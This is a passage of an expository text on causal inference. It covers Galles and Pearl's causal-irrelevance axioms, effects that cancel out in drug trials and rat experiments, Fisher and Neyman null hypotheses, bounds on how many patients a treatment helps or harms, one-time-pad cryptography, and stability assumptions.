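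An arrow always implies influence, but a directed path, which is a series of arrows that all point the same way, does not. The lorry graph is X → W → Y, yet X does not influence Y. Influence does require a directed path, as Bonet also found. Galles and Pearl prove this by substituting equations into one another.

Suppose interventions fix X and perhaps some other variables. We start with the equation for Y and replace each modelled variable on its right-hand side, except X and the other fixed variables, with the right-hand side of that variable's own equation. We repeat this until only X, the other fixed variables and the background variables remain. In a recursive model this process must end, because each replacement brings in only variables that come earlier in the order than the one replaced.

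Every variable that appears during the substitution has a directed path to Y. The variables in Y's own equation have arrows to Y. When we replace a variable V using its equation, the new variables have arrows to V, which already has a directed path to Y. So if there is no directed path from X to Y, X never appears. The final formula then gives Y in terms of the held values and the background state alone, so switching X cannot change Y.

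In the barometer model, S := A × U3 becomes S := U1 × U3. The needle does not appear, so it cannot influence the storm in any context. In the lorry model, the formula for the lamp becomes "1 if X + 2 × U2 > 1". X does appear, as expected from the path, but the formula gives 1 exactly when the machine is on board, whatever the value of X. A path from X to Y shows that X may appear in the formula for Y, but not that X makes a difference to Y's value.

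No other graph would represent the lorry better. Any graph that shows X influencing W and W influencing Y must have a path from X to W and another from W to Y, which together form a path from X to Y. The equations contain information that arrows cannot represent.

### When a path is enough

One variable cannot influence another if no path leads from the first to the second, and it always can if an arrow runs directly from the first to the second. Whether a longer path carries influence depends on the equations. In what Galles and Pearl call stable models, every irrelevance follows from the graph alone, so a path always carries influence, but this is nearly true by definition.

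Halpern gives conditions that are easier to check. Suppose that in one background state Y would have been different if W had been different, and W would have been different if X had been. Then Y would also have been different for some other value of X, provided that:

1. for every value of W, some value of X produces it in that state, and
2. W lies on every path from X to Y.

If some value of W would change Y, then by condition 1 we can set X so that W takes that value. By condition 2, X can affect Y only through W, so Y changes just as if we had set W directly.

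The crate fails condition 1 because in any given state it can produce only two of the four loads. The dog fails it because its bite does not stop the terrorist from pressing. If W has only two values, condition 1 holds automatically, since a variable that can change W can produce both. The result does not cover the mixed population of patients either, because it assumes that both links work in the same background state, and no patient in that population has both working links.

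Halpern gives another set of conditions for causation to carry through a chain, in which each variable has a default value, such as a billiard ball lying still. If the player does nothing, the first ball stays where it is, and if neither the player nor the first ball moves, the second ball stays too. The player's shot is then a cause of the second ball's movement. The dog bite does not fit this pattern, because the terrorist presses the button even if the dog does nothing.

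Halpern suspects that people expect causation to be transitive because most everyday chains are like the billiard balls. His evidence is introspection and an informal poll of colleagues, who found it hard to think of counterexamples. This evidence is weak, though it fits with how contrived the known counterexamples are.

Condition 2 matters less for influence than for total causes, because we can block the other paths by holding variables on them fixed. In a linear recursive model whose variables can take any number as a value, X therefore influences Y whenever there is a path from X to Y. If we hold every variable off the shortest such path fixed, changing X by one unit changes Y by the product of the coefficients along that path, because an arrow that skipped a variable on it would give a shorter path. None of these coefficients is zero, so Y changes. This is why the pill influences thrombosis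 in the model where its total effect is zero.

A threshold removes this guarantee. Suppose a biologist knows that a gene raises the level of a protein, and that the protein triggers cell division above a certain level. She still does not know whether the gene influences cell division. To find out, she would have to check whether the gene can ever raise the protein above that level, or test the gene's effect on cell division directly.

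## A treatment that helps half the patients and harms the other half

To test a gene's effect on cell division directly, the biologist would compare cells that have the gene with cells that lack it. Most experiments test for influence by comparing two groups like this. The groups can have the same overall result even though X makes a difference to every member of both.

Galles and Pearl give a model of this kind, which fits a drug trial. X is 1 if a patient takes a drug, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. U is a trait, such as a variant of a liver enzyme, that is 1 in half of all patients and 0 in the other half. The equations are:

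- X := U
- Y := 1 if X = U, and 0 otherwise

Patients with the trait recover only if they take the drug, and the others recover only if they don't. Under the first equation, patients left to themselves make the choice that leads to recovery, perhaps because those the drug harms feel worse after the first tablet and stop.

| | Recovers with the drug | Recovers without the drug | Recovers if left alone |
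|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with U = 0 | no | yes | yes |
| Patients with U = 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Recovery rate overall | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The drug determines whether each patient recovers, but the recovery rate in a randomised trial would be 50% in both arms. The drug's effects cancel between patients, whereas the pill's effects on thrombosis cancelled within each woman. Fitting everyone with a coil revealed the pill's effects, but this model contains no other variable to hold fixed.

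### Changing an outcome and changing its probability

X has a *distributional influence* on Y if switching X between two values changes the probability distribution of Y, that is, if there are values x, x′ and y such that P(Y_x = y) ≠ P(Y_{x′} = y). Galles and Pearl call the absence of this influence, possibly with other variables Z held fixed, probabilistic causal irrelevance. The drug is irrelevant to recovery in this sense, although it is relevant by their deterministic definition.

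A distributional influence is always an influence, because the probabilities of Y cannot change unless Y changes in some background state. So a real difference between the recovery rates in a trial means that the drug changes whether some patient recovers. But an influence is not always a distributional influence, because a patient who recovers thanks to the drug can offset one whom the drug keeps from recovering.

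As with the pill, the result is also misleading when the effects nearly cancel. If 52% of patients have the trait, then 52% recover with the drug and 48% recover without the drug. Most readers of such a trial would conclude that the drug does very little.

The 100% recovery rate among patients left alone is outside the range of the two trial arms. When we only observe, the recovery rate in a population is a weighted average of the rates among those who happen to take the drug and those who do not, so it must lie between them. Galles and Pearl point out that this rule does not hold for interventions. Each arm of the trial gives all its patients the same treatment, whereas patients left alone get the treatment that matches their trait. If they always chose the wrong treatment (X := 1 − U), none would recover, which is below the rate in both arms.

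Halpern's test for influence compares setting X with leaving it alone. For each patient in the trial, this still gives the same answer as comparing two settings of X, but for recovery rates it does not. When X is left alone, its value differs between patients, so no single setting gives every patient the value they would have had without intervention. Setting X to either value for everyone lowers the recovery rate from 100% to 50%, while switching from one setting to the other leaves it at 50%.

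A trial could use this by adding a third arm, in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Half of them take it, half do not, and all recover. So everyone who would choose the drug recovers on it. Since only half the patients in the drug arm recover, those who would refuse it must all fail to recover on it. By the same reasoning, those who would choose the drug all fail to recover without it. Together, the results of the three arms imply that the drug affects whether each patient recovers, even if nobody has identified the trait. The argument assumes that the drug works the same way whether a patient chooses it or is randomly assigned it.

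### No effect on anyone and no effect on average

Statisticians have two hypotheses for "the treatment does nothing", named after Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. Write Y_i(1) for patient i's outcome with the treatment and Y_i(0) for the outcome without it. Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, state them as follows:

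- Fisher's hypothesis: Y_i(1) = Y_i(0) for every patient i.
- Neyman's hypothesis: the average of Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) over all patients is zero.

Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's. The drug satisfies Neyman's hypothesis and violates Fisher's in every patient.

Fisher's hypothesis is that X does not influence Y in any of the trial patients' background states, with nothing else held fixed. It can therefore be true even if X influences Y, as in a trial of a PKU treatment among children who do not have PKU and whom the treatment does not harm. Neyman's hypothesis is close to the claim that X has no distributional influence on Y. The two are equivalent for yes/no outcomes, because the recovery rate determines the whole distribution, but not for outcomes with more values. Suppose that all patients have a blood pressure of 130, and that a drug raises it to 140 in half of them and lowers it to 120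 in the rest. The average stays the same but the spread increases, which a trial would reveal.

Neyman and Fisher quarrelled over this difference in 1935, when Neyman presented a paper on agricultural experiments to the Royal Statistical Society. *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (2014) describes the dispute. Neyman concluded that in a Latin square, where each treatment appears once in every row and every column of the field, the standard test for comparing treatments had a "tendency to discover differentiation when it does not exist", meaning that it could find differences where there were none on average. Fisher was furious, and remarked that Neyman thought another test would be more important. Both men could be right about a field where a fertiliser helps some plots and harms others, since the fertiliser then affects individual plots but perhaps has no effect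 on average.

In Fisher's randomisation test, the hypothesis is that the drug affects nobody. Suppose 50 of 100 patients, chosen by lot, get the drug. If the hypothesis is true, each patient would have had the same outcome in the other arm, so we can calculate the difference in recovery rates for any other draw. We do this for many random draws. The p-value is the share of draws in which the difference is at least as large as the one observed, and a small p-value counts against the hypothesis.

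Now suppose that exactly 50 of the 100 patients have the trait, and that 27 of them get the drug. Those 27 recover. The other arm contains the remaining 23 patients with the trait, who do not recover, and 27 without it, who do, so each arm has 27 recoveries. The arms would also tie with any other number in place of 27, so the p-value is always 1. The test can never reject Fisher's hypothesis here, although the hypothesis is false for all 100 patients.

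This is an extreme case of a result Sudijono and colleagues prove. In a trial with yes/no outcomes that treats exactly half the patients, Fisher's test at the 5% level rejects at most 5% of the time whenever the treatment helps as many patients as it harms. The same holds if researchers match patients in pairs and treat one of each pair or, with a slightly different measure of the effect, if they toss a fair coin for each patient. When the arms are unequal, doubling the one-sided p-value gives a valid test of whether the average effect is zero or negative. With more than two possible outcomes, the guarantee can fail.

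This guarantee lets researchers interested in averages run one test, whereas an older exact method required them to repeat the test for many patterns of individual effects that add up to zero. But it also means that a larger trial does not make the test any better at detecting a drug whose benefits and harms balance.

*A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding 2014) describes a paradox about the two hypotheses. If there is an effect on average, there must be an effect on someone, so anyone who rejects Neyman's hypothesis should also reject Fisher's. In many realistic experiments, however, the usual tests reject Neyman's hypothesis but not Fisher's, even if the effect is the same for everyone. Fisher's hypothesis is also false in such cases, but its test is less likely to reject it. Someone who wants to know whether a treatment influences anybody may therefore do better with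 a test for the average.

### Two outcomes for the same patient

The definition by Mossé and colleagues counts the drug as an influence because it refers to what would happen to the same individual under two interventions. In their notation, V_i influences V_j if there are values v and v′ of V_j, and interventions α and α′ that differ only in the value they impose on V_i, such that

P([α]V_j = v ∧ [α′]V_j = v′) > 0.

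Here "[α]V_j = v" means that V_j would take the value v under α, and "∧" means "and". The interventions differ in the value of V_i, while v and v′ are values of V_j. The definition also implicitly requires v and v′ to be different. Otherwise the barometer needle would count as influencing the storm, since on a dry day there is no storm whether someone sets the needle to "low" or "normal".

For the drug, let α be do(X = 1) and α′ be do(X = 0). The probability that a patient would recover with the drug and not recover without it is 1/2. The definition requires only a positive probability, so the drug influences recovery. Mossé and colleagues use the relation to order the variables in a model, and a difference in some individuals is enough for that purpose.

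But a trial does not measure this probability, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it on the same occasion. The drug arm shows how many patients would recover with the drug, and the other arm shows how many would fail to recover without it, but neither shows how many would do both. Multiplying the two rates gives 1/4, which would be correct only if the two outcomes were independent. If a drug does nothing and half the patients recover anyway (Y := U), 50% again recover in each arm, but the probability is 0. No trial with these two arms could distinguish the two drugs, however many patients it had.

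This is an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem, which Mossé and colleagues cite. Correlations do not generally determine what interventions would do, and the results of interventions do not generally determine what would have happened to the same individual under a different intervention. The obstacle is a lack of evidence, not the difficulty of the calculations. Mossé and colleagues prove that working out what follows from a set of causal assumptions is no harder computationally than working out what follows from purely probabilistic ones.

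With a chronic illness such as migraine, doctors can get closer to learning how a drug affects a particular patient by giving it in some months and not in others. This works if the patient's background state stays the same from month to month and the drug's effect wears off in between. It cannot work for an illness from which people either recover or die.

### What two recovery rates imply

A trial still limits how many patients the drug can matter to. Suppose 70% recover with the drug and 50% without it. There are four kinds of patient, and their shares have to add up to these rates. The last two columns show the extreme possibilities:

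| Kind of patient | With the drug | Without the drug | Fewest influenced | Most influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | recovers | recovers | 50% | 20% |
| Helped | recovers | does not | 20% | 50% |
| Harmed | does not | recovers | 0% | 30% |
| Never recovers | does not | does not | 30% | 0% |
| **Influenced in total** | | | **20%** | **80%** |

The drug harms patients who would recover without it but not with it. Since 50% would recover without it and 30% would not recover with it, it harms at most 30%. The recovery rate is 20 percentage points higher with the drug, so the share of patients it helps must exceed the share it harms by 20 points. The drug therefore changes the outcome for at least 20% of patients, if it harms none, and at most 80%, if it harms 30% and helps 50%.

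If p_D is the recovery rate with the drug and p_N the rate without it, *Starting Small* (2024) gives the general formulas:

- The share harmed lies between max(0, p_N − p_D) and min(p_N, 1 − p_D).
- The share helped equals the share harmed plus p_D − p_N.

*High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) traces these limits to George Boole in 1854 and Maurice Fréchet in 1935. *What's the Harm?* (2022) proves that the limits are sharp, meaning that the data alone cannot narrow them.

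When both recovery rates are 50%, the formulas allow the drug to harm anywhere from 0% to 50% of patients and help the same share, so it may affect none of them or all of them. The range is narrower if 5% recover in each arm. The drug can then help at most 5% and harm at most 5%, so it affects no more than 10%.

If we assume that the drug harms nobody, it helps exactly 20% of patients in the 70/50 trial and none in the 50/50 trial. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) warns that people often misunderstand this, and that even a randomised trial cannot determine the probability of benefit without strong, untestable assumptions. A trial could refute the assumption of no harm by showing that fewer patients recovered with the drug than without it, but could not confirm it.

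It is better to measure something about the patients. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) gives a version of the harm limits that uses patients' traits, which amounts to calculating the limits within each group and averaging them. Suppose a blood test for U is right in 80% of patients. Among those who test positive, 80% recover with the drug and 20% without it, so the drug helps between 60% and 80% of them and harms at most 20%. Among those who test negative, the recovery rates are reversed, so the drug harms between 60% and 80% and helps at most 20%. Over both groups, the drug helps between 30% and 50% of patients and harms between 30% and 50%. It therefore changes the outcome for at least 60% of patients, whereas the same trial without the blood test could not rule out that it changes the outcome for none. A perfect test would raise that minimum to 100%.

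Even if the same number of patients recover either way, a doctor has two reasons to want to know whether a drug does nothing or helps half the patients and harms the other half. The first is that a drug that helps half and harms half can cure everybody once we know who is who, while a drug that does nothing is useless. The second is that many people think it worse to harm a patient than to fail to help one. If we count each harm as twice as bad as a benefit is good, the drug in the 70/50 trial scores between +20 and −10 per 100 patients, depending on how many it harms, although its average effect is clearly positive. *Starting Small* considers the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case within the limits. Under the values assumed there, this means comparing the average benefit with a nonzero threshold that depends on the recovery rates.

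### The one-time pad

Cancellation of this kind is a nuisance in medicine, but cryptographers create it on purpose. In a one-time pad, the sender has a message M, here a single bit (0 or 1), and a key K, which is a random bit that only the sender and the receiver know. The ciphertext C, which anyone may read, is:

C := M + K, where 1 + 1 counts as 0.

The ciphertext C is 0 if the message and the key match and 1 if they differ. This has the same structure as the drug trial, with the message as the treatment, the key as the trait and the ciphertext as the outcome.

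| | K = 0 | K = 1 | Probability that C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| M = 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

An eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext C learns nothing about the message M, because both messages produce each ciphertext equally often. The receiver adds the key K to C, modulo 2, to recover M. M influences C, since changing M flips C whatever the key is. But M has no distributional influence on C unless we hold K fixed. If we hold K at 0, C equals M, and if we hold it at 1, C is the opposite of M.

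The secrecy depends on a fair key. If K were 1 with probability 60%, C would be 1 in 60% of cases when M = 0 and in 40% when M = 1. An eavesdropper who thought both messages equally likely and then saw C = 1 could guess M = 0 and be right 60% of the time.

M influences C whether we treat the key K as a background variable or a modelled one. If K is a background variable, as the trait was in the drug trial, M changes C in every background state. If K is modelled, we can hold it fixed, and M again changes C. But M has distributional influence on C only if K is modelled, because otherwise we cannot hold K fixed, and M never changes the distribution of C.

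We can also detect the influence by observing the key without setting it. *A general framework for cyclic and fine-tuned causal models* (Vilasini and Colbeck, 2022) gives the example of a general who has to send a one-bit message M to an ally through two lieutenants, one of whom is a traitor. The general gives each lieutenant one bit, and the two bits match if M = 0 and differ if M = 1. If each bit by itself is equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither lieutenant learns anything about M. Changing M changes the joint distribution of the bits but not the distribution of either one, so the ally can recover M by comparing them. A blood test in the drug trial works in the same way, since the drug changes the joint distribution of trait and recovery.

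### "Affects" relations in physics

Vilasini and Colbeck are physicists, and they developed a vocabulary for such cases. For them, X *affects* Y if, for some value x, setting X to x changes the distribution of Y compared with no intervention at all:

P(Y | do(X = x)) ≠ P(Y).

If X has a distributional influence on Y, then X affects Y, since two different distributions of Y cannot both match its distribution without intervention. The reverse is false, because the drug affects recovery but has no distributional influence on it. In a similarly structured example from Vilasini and Colbeck, X affects Y although the two are uncorrelated both before and after the intervention.

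In the one-time pad, the message does not affect the ciphertext even in this sense. The sender does not choose the message to suit the key, so C is 1 half the time with or without an intervention on M. Vilasini and Colbeck therefore add a second relation. X affects Y *given do(Z)* if, for some values x and z,

P(Y | do(X = x), do(Z = z)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

Grothus (2022) analyzes the one-time pad in *Compatibility of Cyclic Causal Structures with Spacetime in General Theories*. When the message M is equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither M nor the key K affects the ciphertext C on its own. Setting both M and K does affect C, and M affects C given do(K).

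When setting several variables together affects an outcome, some of them may contribute nothing. For example, setting the message M, the key K and the colour of the envelope together affects C, but the colour has no effect once we have set the other two. Vilasini and Colbeck call such a relation reducible. If every variable in the group affects the outcome once we have set the rest, the relation is irreducible, and they prove that each variable is then a cause of the outcome. We can therefore infer that M and K are both causes of C, even though neither affects it alone.

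A model is *fine-tuned*, or unfaithful, if some variables are independent only because influences cancel exactly. Researchers often exclude such models because a little noise destroys the independence, as with the 60% key. The second relation is rarely needed in models that are not fine-tuned. *Characterizing Signalling* (2024) proves that if a set X affects a set Y given do(Z) in such a model, then some variable in X also affects some variable in Y with nothing held fixed. But the one-time pad needs fine-tuning to be secure, and some theories in physics also rely on fine-tuning.

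The physical question is how causation relates to the rule that nobody can send a signal faster than light. Without fine-tuning, every influence can carry a signal, so the rule implies that light must have time to travel from a cause to its effect. Fine-tuning allows influences that cannot carry a signal. In a proposal known as jamming, Alice, Bob and Charlie are too far apart for light to pass between them during the experiment. Alice and Charlie each get a random bit, and Bob's choice decides whether the two bits match, but each bit alone is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

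Bob's choice affects the pair of bits without affecting either bit, just as the general's message did. Alice and Charlie can notice this only by comparing their results. If the three are placed so that light from Bob reaches every point where the results could be compared, it seems that Bob cannot use the influence to send them a message faster than light, even though the influence itself is faster than light. Quantum theory does not allow jamming, which belongs to hypothetical theories that go beyond it. Vilasini and Colbeck reported a way to use jamming to send signals faster than light, contrary to what its proponents had claimed.

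To check whether a theory permits such signals, we have to consider relations given do(Z) as well as what each intervention does alone, because someone who controls the key and sees the ciphertext can read the message. Vilasini and Colbeck build their rule against signalling on these relations and find that it still allows some strange cases. For example, it is mathematically possible for a causal loop, in which two events influence each other, to exist in ordinary space-time and be detectable by experiment without allowing signals faster than light.

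They also point out that experimenters who could observe and set every variable, including the noise variables, could find every arrow in a causal graph by testing for direct causes. A cryptographer who has the key can do this, but a doctor usually cannot change a patient's enzymes and, until somebody discovers that the enzyme matters, does not know which patients to compare.

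## Diet, exercise and tumours in rats: inferring influence from partial experiments

If researchers cannot run the experiment that would settle a question, they may be able to infer its result from other experiments. Galles and Pearl introduce their work with two such questions about laboratory rats.

Suppose changing rats' diet has no effect on tumours when we hold their exercise constant, and changing their exercise has no effect when we hold their diet constant. Does it follow that changing their diet has no effect when we let them exercise as they like? A new diet may make them more or less active, so diet and exercise would change together, and neither experiment changed both.

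The other question is about the temperature in the cage. Suppose temperature has no effect on exercise when diet is held constant, and no effect on what the rats choose to eat when exercise is held constant. Does it follow that temperature has no effect on exercise when the rats choose their own food?

The answer to both questions is yes if "no effect" means that no rat is any different, but no if it means only that the proportion of rats with tumours, or of active rats, stays the same.

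### Diet and tumours

Let D be a rat's diet, E its exercise, and C whether it gets a tumour. Take one rat, in background state u, and two diets, d and d′. Left to itself, the rat would do some amount of exercise e on diet d, and some amount e′, perhaps a different one, on diet d′. The argument has four steps:

1. C_d(u) = C_{d,e}(u), because making the rat exercise exactly as much as it would have done anyway changes nothing.
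2. C_{d,e}(u) = C_{d′,e}(u), because diet has no effect when exercise is constant.
3. C_{d′,e}(u) = C_{d′,e′}(u), because exercise has no effect when diet is constant.
4. C_{d′,e′}(u) = C_{d′}(u), for the same reason as step 1.

So the rat gets a tumour on both diets or on neither. The same steps work if we hold further variables fixed throughout.

Steps 1 and 4 rely on composition, the property that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes no other variable. In symbols, if W_x(u) = w, then Y_{x,w}(u) = Y_x(u). Galles and Pearl say they learned of it from the epidemiologist James Robins.

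Composition holds for interventions in a model, but not for everything an experimenter might do. A rat forced to run on a treadmill may be more stressed than one that runs the same distance by choice, and stress might affect tumours. The treadmill would then affect tumours by a route that bypasses exercise, so by Woodward's conditions it would not be an intervention on exercise.

### Temperature and exercise

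If there is no feedback, the second question is easy, because either exercise does not depend on diet or diet does not depend on exercise. If exercise does not depend on diet, holding diet constant does not affect exercise, so the experiment with constant diet already answers the question. If diet does not depend on exercise, the other experiment shows that temperature does not change diet. Diet then stays constant by itself, and temperature has no effect on exercise when diet is constant.

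With feedback, diet and exercise may each depend on the other, so we need a different argument. Let e and d be the exercise and diet that the rat chooses at temperature t.

1. By composition, E_{t,d}(u) = e and D_{t,e}(u) = d.
2. By the two experiments, changing the temperature to t′ makes no difference here, so E_{t′,d}(u) = e and D_{t′,e}(u) = d.
3. So at t′, diet d leads to exercise e and exercise e leads to diet d. The rat would therefore choose both without any further intervention, and E_{t′}(u) = e.

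Step 3 uses a property called reversibility, which says that if Y_{x,w}(u) = y and W_{x,y}(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y. It holds because the values y and w together solve the equations, and Galles and Pearl consider only models whose equations have exactly one solution for each background state, whichever variables we set.

They illustrate how reversibility can fail with two players who each copy the other's last move. Forcing either one to cooperate makes the other cooperate, but both may keep defecting when nobody forces them. Adding the previous moves to the model restores reversibility. In a recursive model, reversibility follows from composition.

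A third property, effectiveness, is that a variable we set to x takes the value x. *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* proves that composition and effectiveness are complete for recursive models, meaning that every general law about potential responses in such models follows from them. Both also hold in David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, in which "if A had happened, B would have" is true if, among the possible worlds where A happens, B happens in those most similar to ours. Reversibility does not hold in Lewis's theory, so structural models of systems with feedback obey a law that does not follow from his axioms.

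### Five axioms

Write (X ↛ Y | Z) for "X is causally irrelevant to Y given Z", in the deterministic sense that covers every background state and any other variables we might hold fixed. X, Y, Z and W may each be a group of variables, and XW means X and W together. Galles and Pearl give five axioms:

- **Right decomposition:** (X ↛ YW | Z) ⇒ (X ↛ Y | Z) and (X ↛ W | Z). If X makes no difference to Y and W together, it makes no difference to either.
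- **Left decomposition:** (XW ↛ Y | Z) ⇒ (X ↛ Y | Z) and (W ↛ Y | Z). If changing X and W together never changes Y, changing one of them never does.
- **Strong union:** (X ↛ Y | Z) ⇒ (X ↛ Y | ZW). Holding more variables fixed never makes an irrelevant variable relevant.
- **Right intersection:** (X ↛ Y | ZW) and (X ↛ W | ZY) ⇒ (X ↛ YW | Z). If X makes no difference to Y when we hold W fixed, and none to W when we hold Y fixed, it makes no difference to either when we hold neither.
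- **Left intersection:** (X ↛ Y | ZW) and (W ↛ Y | ZX) ⇒ (XW ↛ Y | Z). If X and W each make no difference to Y when we hold the other fixed, changing both makes no difference.

For the tumours, the experiments established (D ↛ C | E) and (E ↛ C | D). Left intersection gives (DE ↛ C), and left decomposition then gives (D ↛ C). For the temperature, they established (T ↛ E | D) and (T ↛ D | E). Right intersection gives (T ↛ DE), and right decomposition gives (T ↛ E).

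The paper's only proof of right decomposition is that it "holds trivially", but the rule is false under the paper's own definition. Suppose a food supplement S causes tumours only in rats that we make exercise more or less than they naturally would. A rat's exercise E is set by its natural level U, so E := U, and it gets a tumour (C = 1) if S = 1 and E differs from U. Giving the supplement and changing nothing else never affects exercise or tumours, so (S ↛ CE) is true. We can't hold exercise fixed when testing this, because exercise is one of the outcomes, but we can when testing (S ↛ C). If we make a naturally lazy rat run, the supplement gives it a tumour, so (S ↛ C) is false. A model with these equations is in the appendix to Galles and Pearl, where it refutes a different rule.

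Bonet uses a weaker axiom, which he takes from Pearl's book *Causality* and proves: (X ↛ YW | Z) and (X ↛ Y | ZW) ⇒ (X ↛ Y | Z). The extra premise is that X makes no difference to Y when we also hold W fixed. The temperature argument is still valid under this axiom, because its extra premise is (T ↛ E | D), which the first experiment established.

### The same inferences from tumour rates

Both arguments followed a single rat through several experiments, which is impossible if the outcome is a tumour. A researcher would instead compare the tumour rates of different groups. For distributional irrelevance, Galles and Pearl found only two axioms that hold in every model, right decomposition and left intersection. Right decomposition is valid in this version because the definition holds only Z fixed.

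Left intersection still tells us that changing diet and exercise together does not change the tumour rate, but it does not follow that changing diet alone leaves the rate as it is. The paper's counterexample fits the rats. Let D be 1 for a rich diet and 0 for a plain one, and E be 1 for a lot of exercise and 0 for a little. Half of the rats have a hidden trait (U = 1), which determines both choices:

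- D := U
- E := U
- C := 1 if an odd number of D, E and U are 1, and 0 otherwise

| What we set | Rats with U = 0 | Rats with U = 1 | Tumour rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no tumour | tumour | 50% |
| Rich diet, a lot of exercise | no tumour | tumour | 50% |
| Rich diet, little exercise | tumour | no tumour | 50% |
| Plain diet, a lot of exercise | tumour | no tumour | 50% |
| Plain diet, little exercise | no tumour | tumour | 50% |
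| Rich diet only | tumour | tumour | 100% |
| Plain diet only | no tumour | no tumour | 0% |

A trial that sets both diet and exercise finds a tumour rate of 50% in all four arms. Researchers might then recommend the rich diet, but every rat that ate it while choosing its own exercise would get a tumour. When rats choose their own exercise, E equals U, so the two add an even number to the count and the tumour depends on diet alone. Setting the exercise breaks the link between E and U. Before the trial, researchers would have seen tumours in exactly the rats that chose the rich diet, but the trial would have made this look like confounding.

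This does not contradict the argument about the single rat, because that argument's premises are false here. With exercise fixed, switching the diet changes the outcome for every rat, but the changes cancel out, as they did with the drug in the previous section. If the trait is inherited, a trial on genetically identical rats would reveal the effect, because the tumour rate would be 0% in two of the four arms and 100% in the other two.

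How large the error can be depends on how common tumours are. Some rats would exercise a lot on the rich diet and get a tumour. By composition, they would also get one if we set both the rich diet and a lot of exercise, so their share of all rats is at most the tumour rate in that arm. The same holds for rats that would exercise little and get a tumour, using the arm with the rich diet and little exercise. The tumour rate when we set only the rich diet is therefore at most the sum of the rates in the two rich-diet arms. This bound follows from an inequality that Galles and Pearl prove for all models. In the example, the sum is 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. But if the rate is 5% in all four arms, setting the diet alone gives a rate between 0% and 10%. Both extremes are possible, for instance if a tenth of the rats follow the equations above and the rest never get tumours.

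The temperature inference fails in the same way. Suppose the trait U determines what a rat chooses to eat (D := U), and the rat is active if an odd number of T, D and U are 1, where T = 1 is a warm cage. Temperature never affects diet. If we set the diet, half the rats are active at either temperature, so temperature seems to have no effect on exercise. But if the rats choose their own food, D and U are equal and cancel, so all the rats are active in a warm cage and none in a cool one. This example violates the right intersection axiom. Galles and Pearl show that the trait need not be a background variable, since the axiom also fails if the model has an equation for the trait. They add that right intersection can fail only if the graph contains a loop when we ignore the direction of the arrows, like the one here from the trait to diet, to exercise and back to the trait.

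### Stable models and paths

Galles and Pearl admit that simple real-life examples of such failures are hard to find. They suggest two reasons why the missing axioms nevertheless seem obvious. We may think about causes deterministically, in which case the five axioms are the relevant ones, or models like the one above may be rare, and we can exclude them by assumption.

They propose assuming stability. An irrelevance is stable if it holds however we change the equations, as long as each equation keeps the same variables on its right-hand side. A model is stable if all its irrelevances are. The rat model is not stable, because if C were 1 whenever *any* of D, E and U was 1, diet would change the tumour rate in rats that exercise little.

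They prove that, in a stable model, X is distributionally irrelevant to Y given Z if and only if every directed path from X to Y passes through a variable in Z.

If Z intercepts every path, X cannot matter. This half of the theorem needs no assumption about stability, because it follows from the substitution argument in the previous sections. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses this half for every model that fits a given graph without feedback. Vilasini and Colbeck prove a more general rule for ignoring interventions that holds even in fine-tuned models with feedback.

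Conversely, if X is stably irrelevant to Y, Z must intercept every path from X to Y. Suppose a path avoids Z. We can then rewrite the equations along it so that each variable is 1 whenever the one before it is 1, and choose the remaining equations so that Y is not already certain to be 1. Setting X to 1 now makes Y equal 1, so X is relevant. Since each equation in the new model has the same variables as in the old one, the irrelevance in the old model was not stable.

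If the rat model is stable, tumour rates are therefore enough to answer the question about diet. Suppose a path led from diet to tumours, and take the last point on it that is either diet or exercise. From there, the path reaches tumours without passing through the other variable. If that point is diet, exercise does not intercept every path from diet, which contradicts the first experiment. If it is exercise, diet does not intercept every path from exercise, which contradicts the second. So there is no such path, and diet has no effect on tumours. For temperature, we look instead at the first point where a path from temperature reaches diet or exercise.

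Path interception obeys the axiom of transitivity. If Z intercepts every path from X to Y, then for any other variable V, Z intercepts either every path from X to V or every path from V to Y. Deterministic irrelevance does not obey this axiom, because a threshold can stop an influence halfway, as in the lorry example. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) assumes stability so that it can use transitivity.

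### Is stability a safe assumption?

The usual defence applies to faithfulness, the corresponding assumption about observed correlations. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* *(2024)* explains that the distributions that violate faithfulness have measure zero. Roughly, if the strengths of all the influences were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of exact cancellation would be zero.

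But researchers work with limited data, so they can detect only effects that are large enough. The same paper describes a stronger assumption, that every dependence the graph allows produces a correlation above some threshold, and violations of it do not have measure zero. Suppose that 51% of the rats have the trait instead of 50%. With exercise fixed, the tumour rate is then 49% on one diet and 51% on the other. A trial would need nearly 10,000 rats in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Yet changing only the diet, with exercise and the trait both held fixed, still takes the rate from 0% to 100%. *Active causal structure learning with advice* (2023) likewise warns that faithfulness may fail in reality, especially in finite samples.

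The defence also does not cover thresholds. In the lorry model, the crate weighed one tonne, but any lighter crate would also have made no difference to the lamp. The irrelevance holds over a range of weights, so it would not be improbable even if the weight were drawn at random. The model only adds up loads and compares the total with a limit. Even simple equations in which nothing has a negative effect can therefore be unstable, as Galles and Pearl point out.

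We should also expect near cancellation in living things, since a rat's body, like a house with a thermostat, regulates its own temperature.

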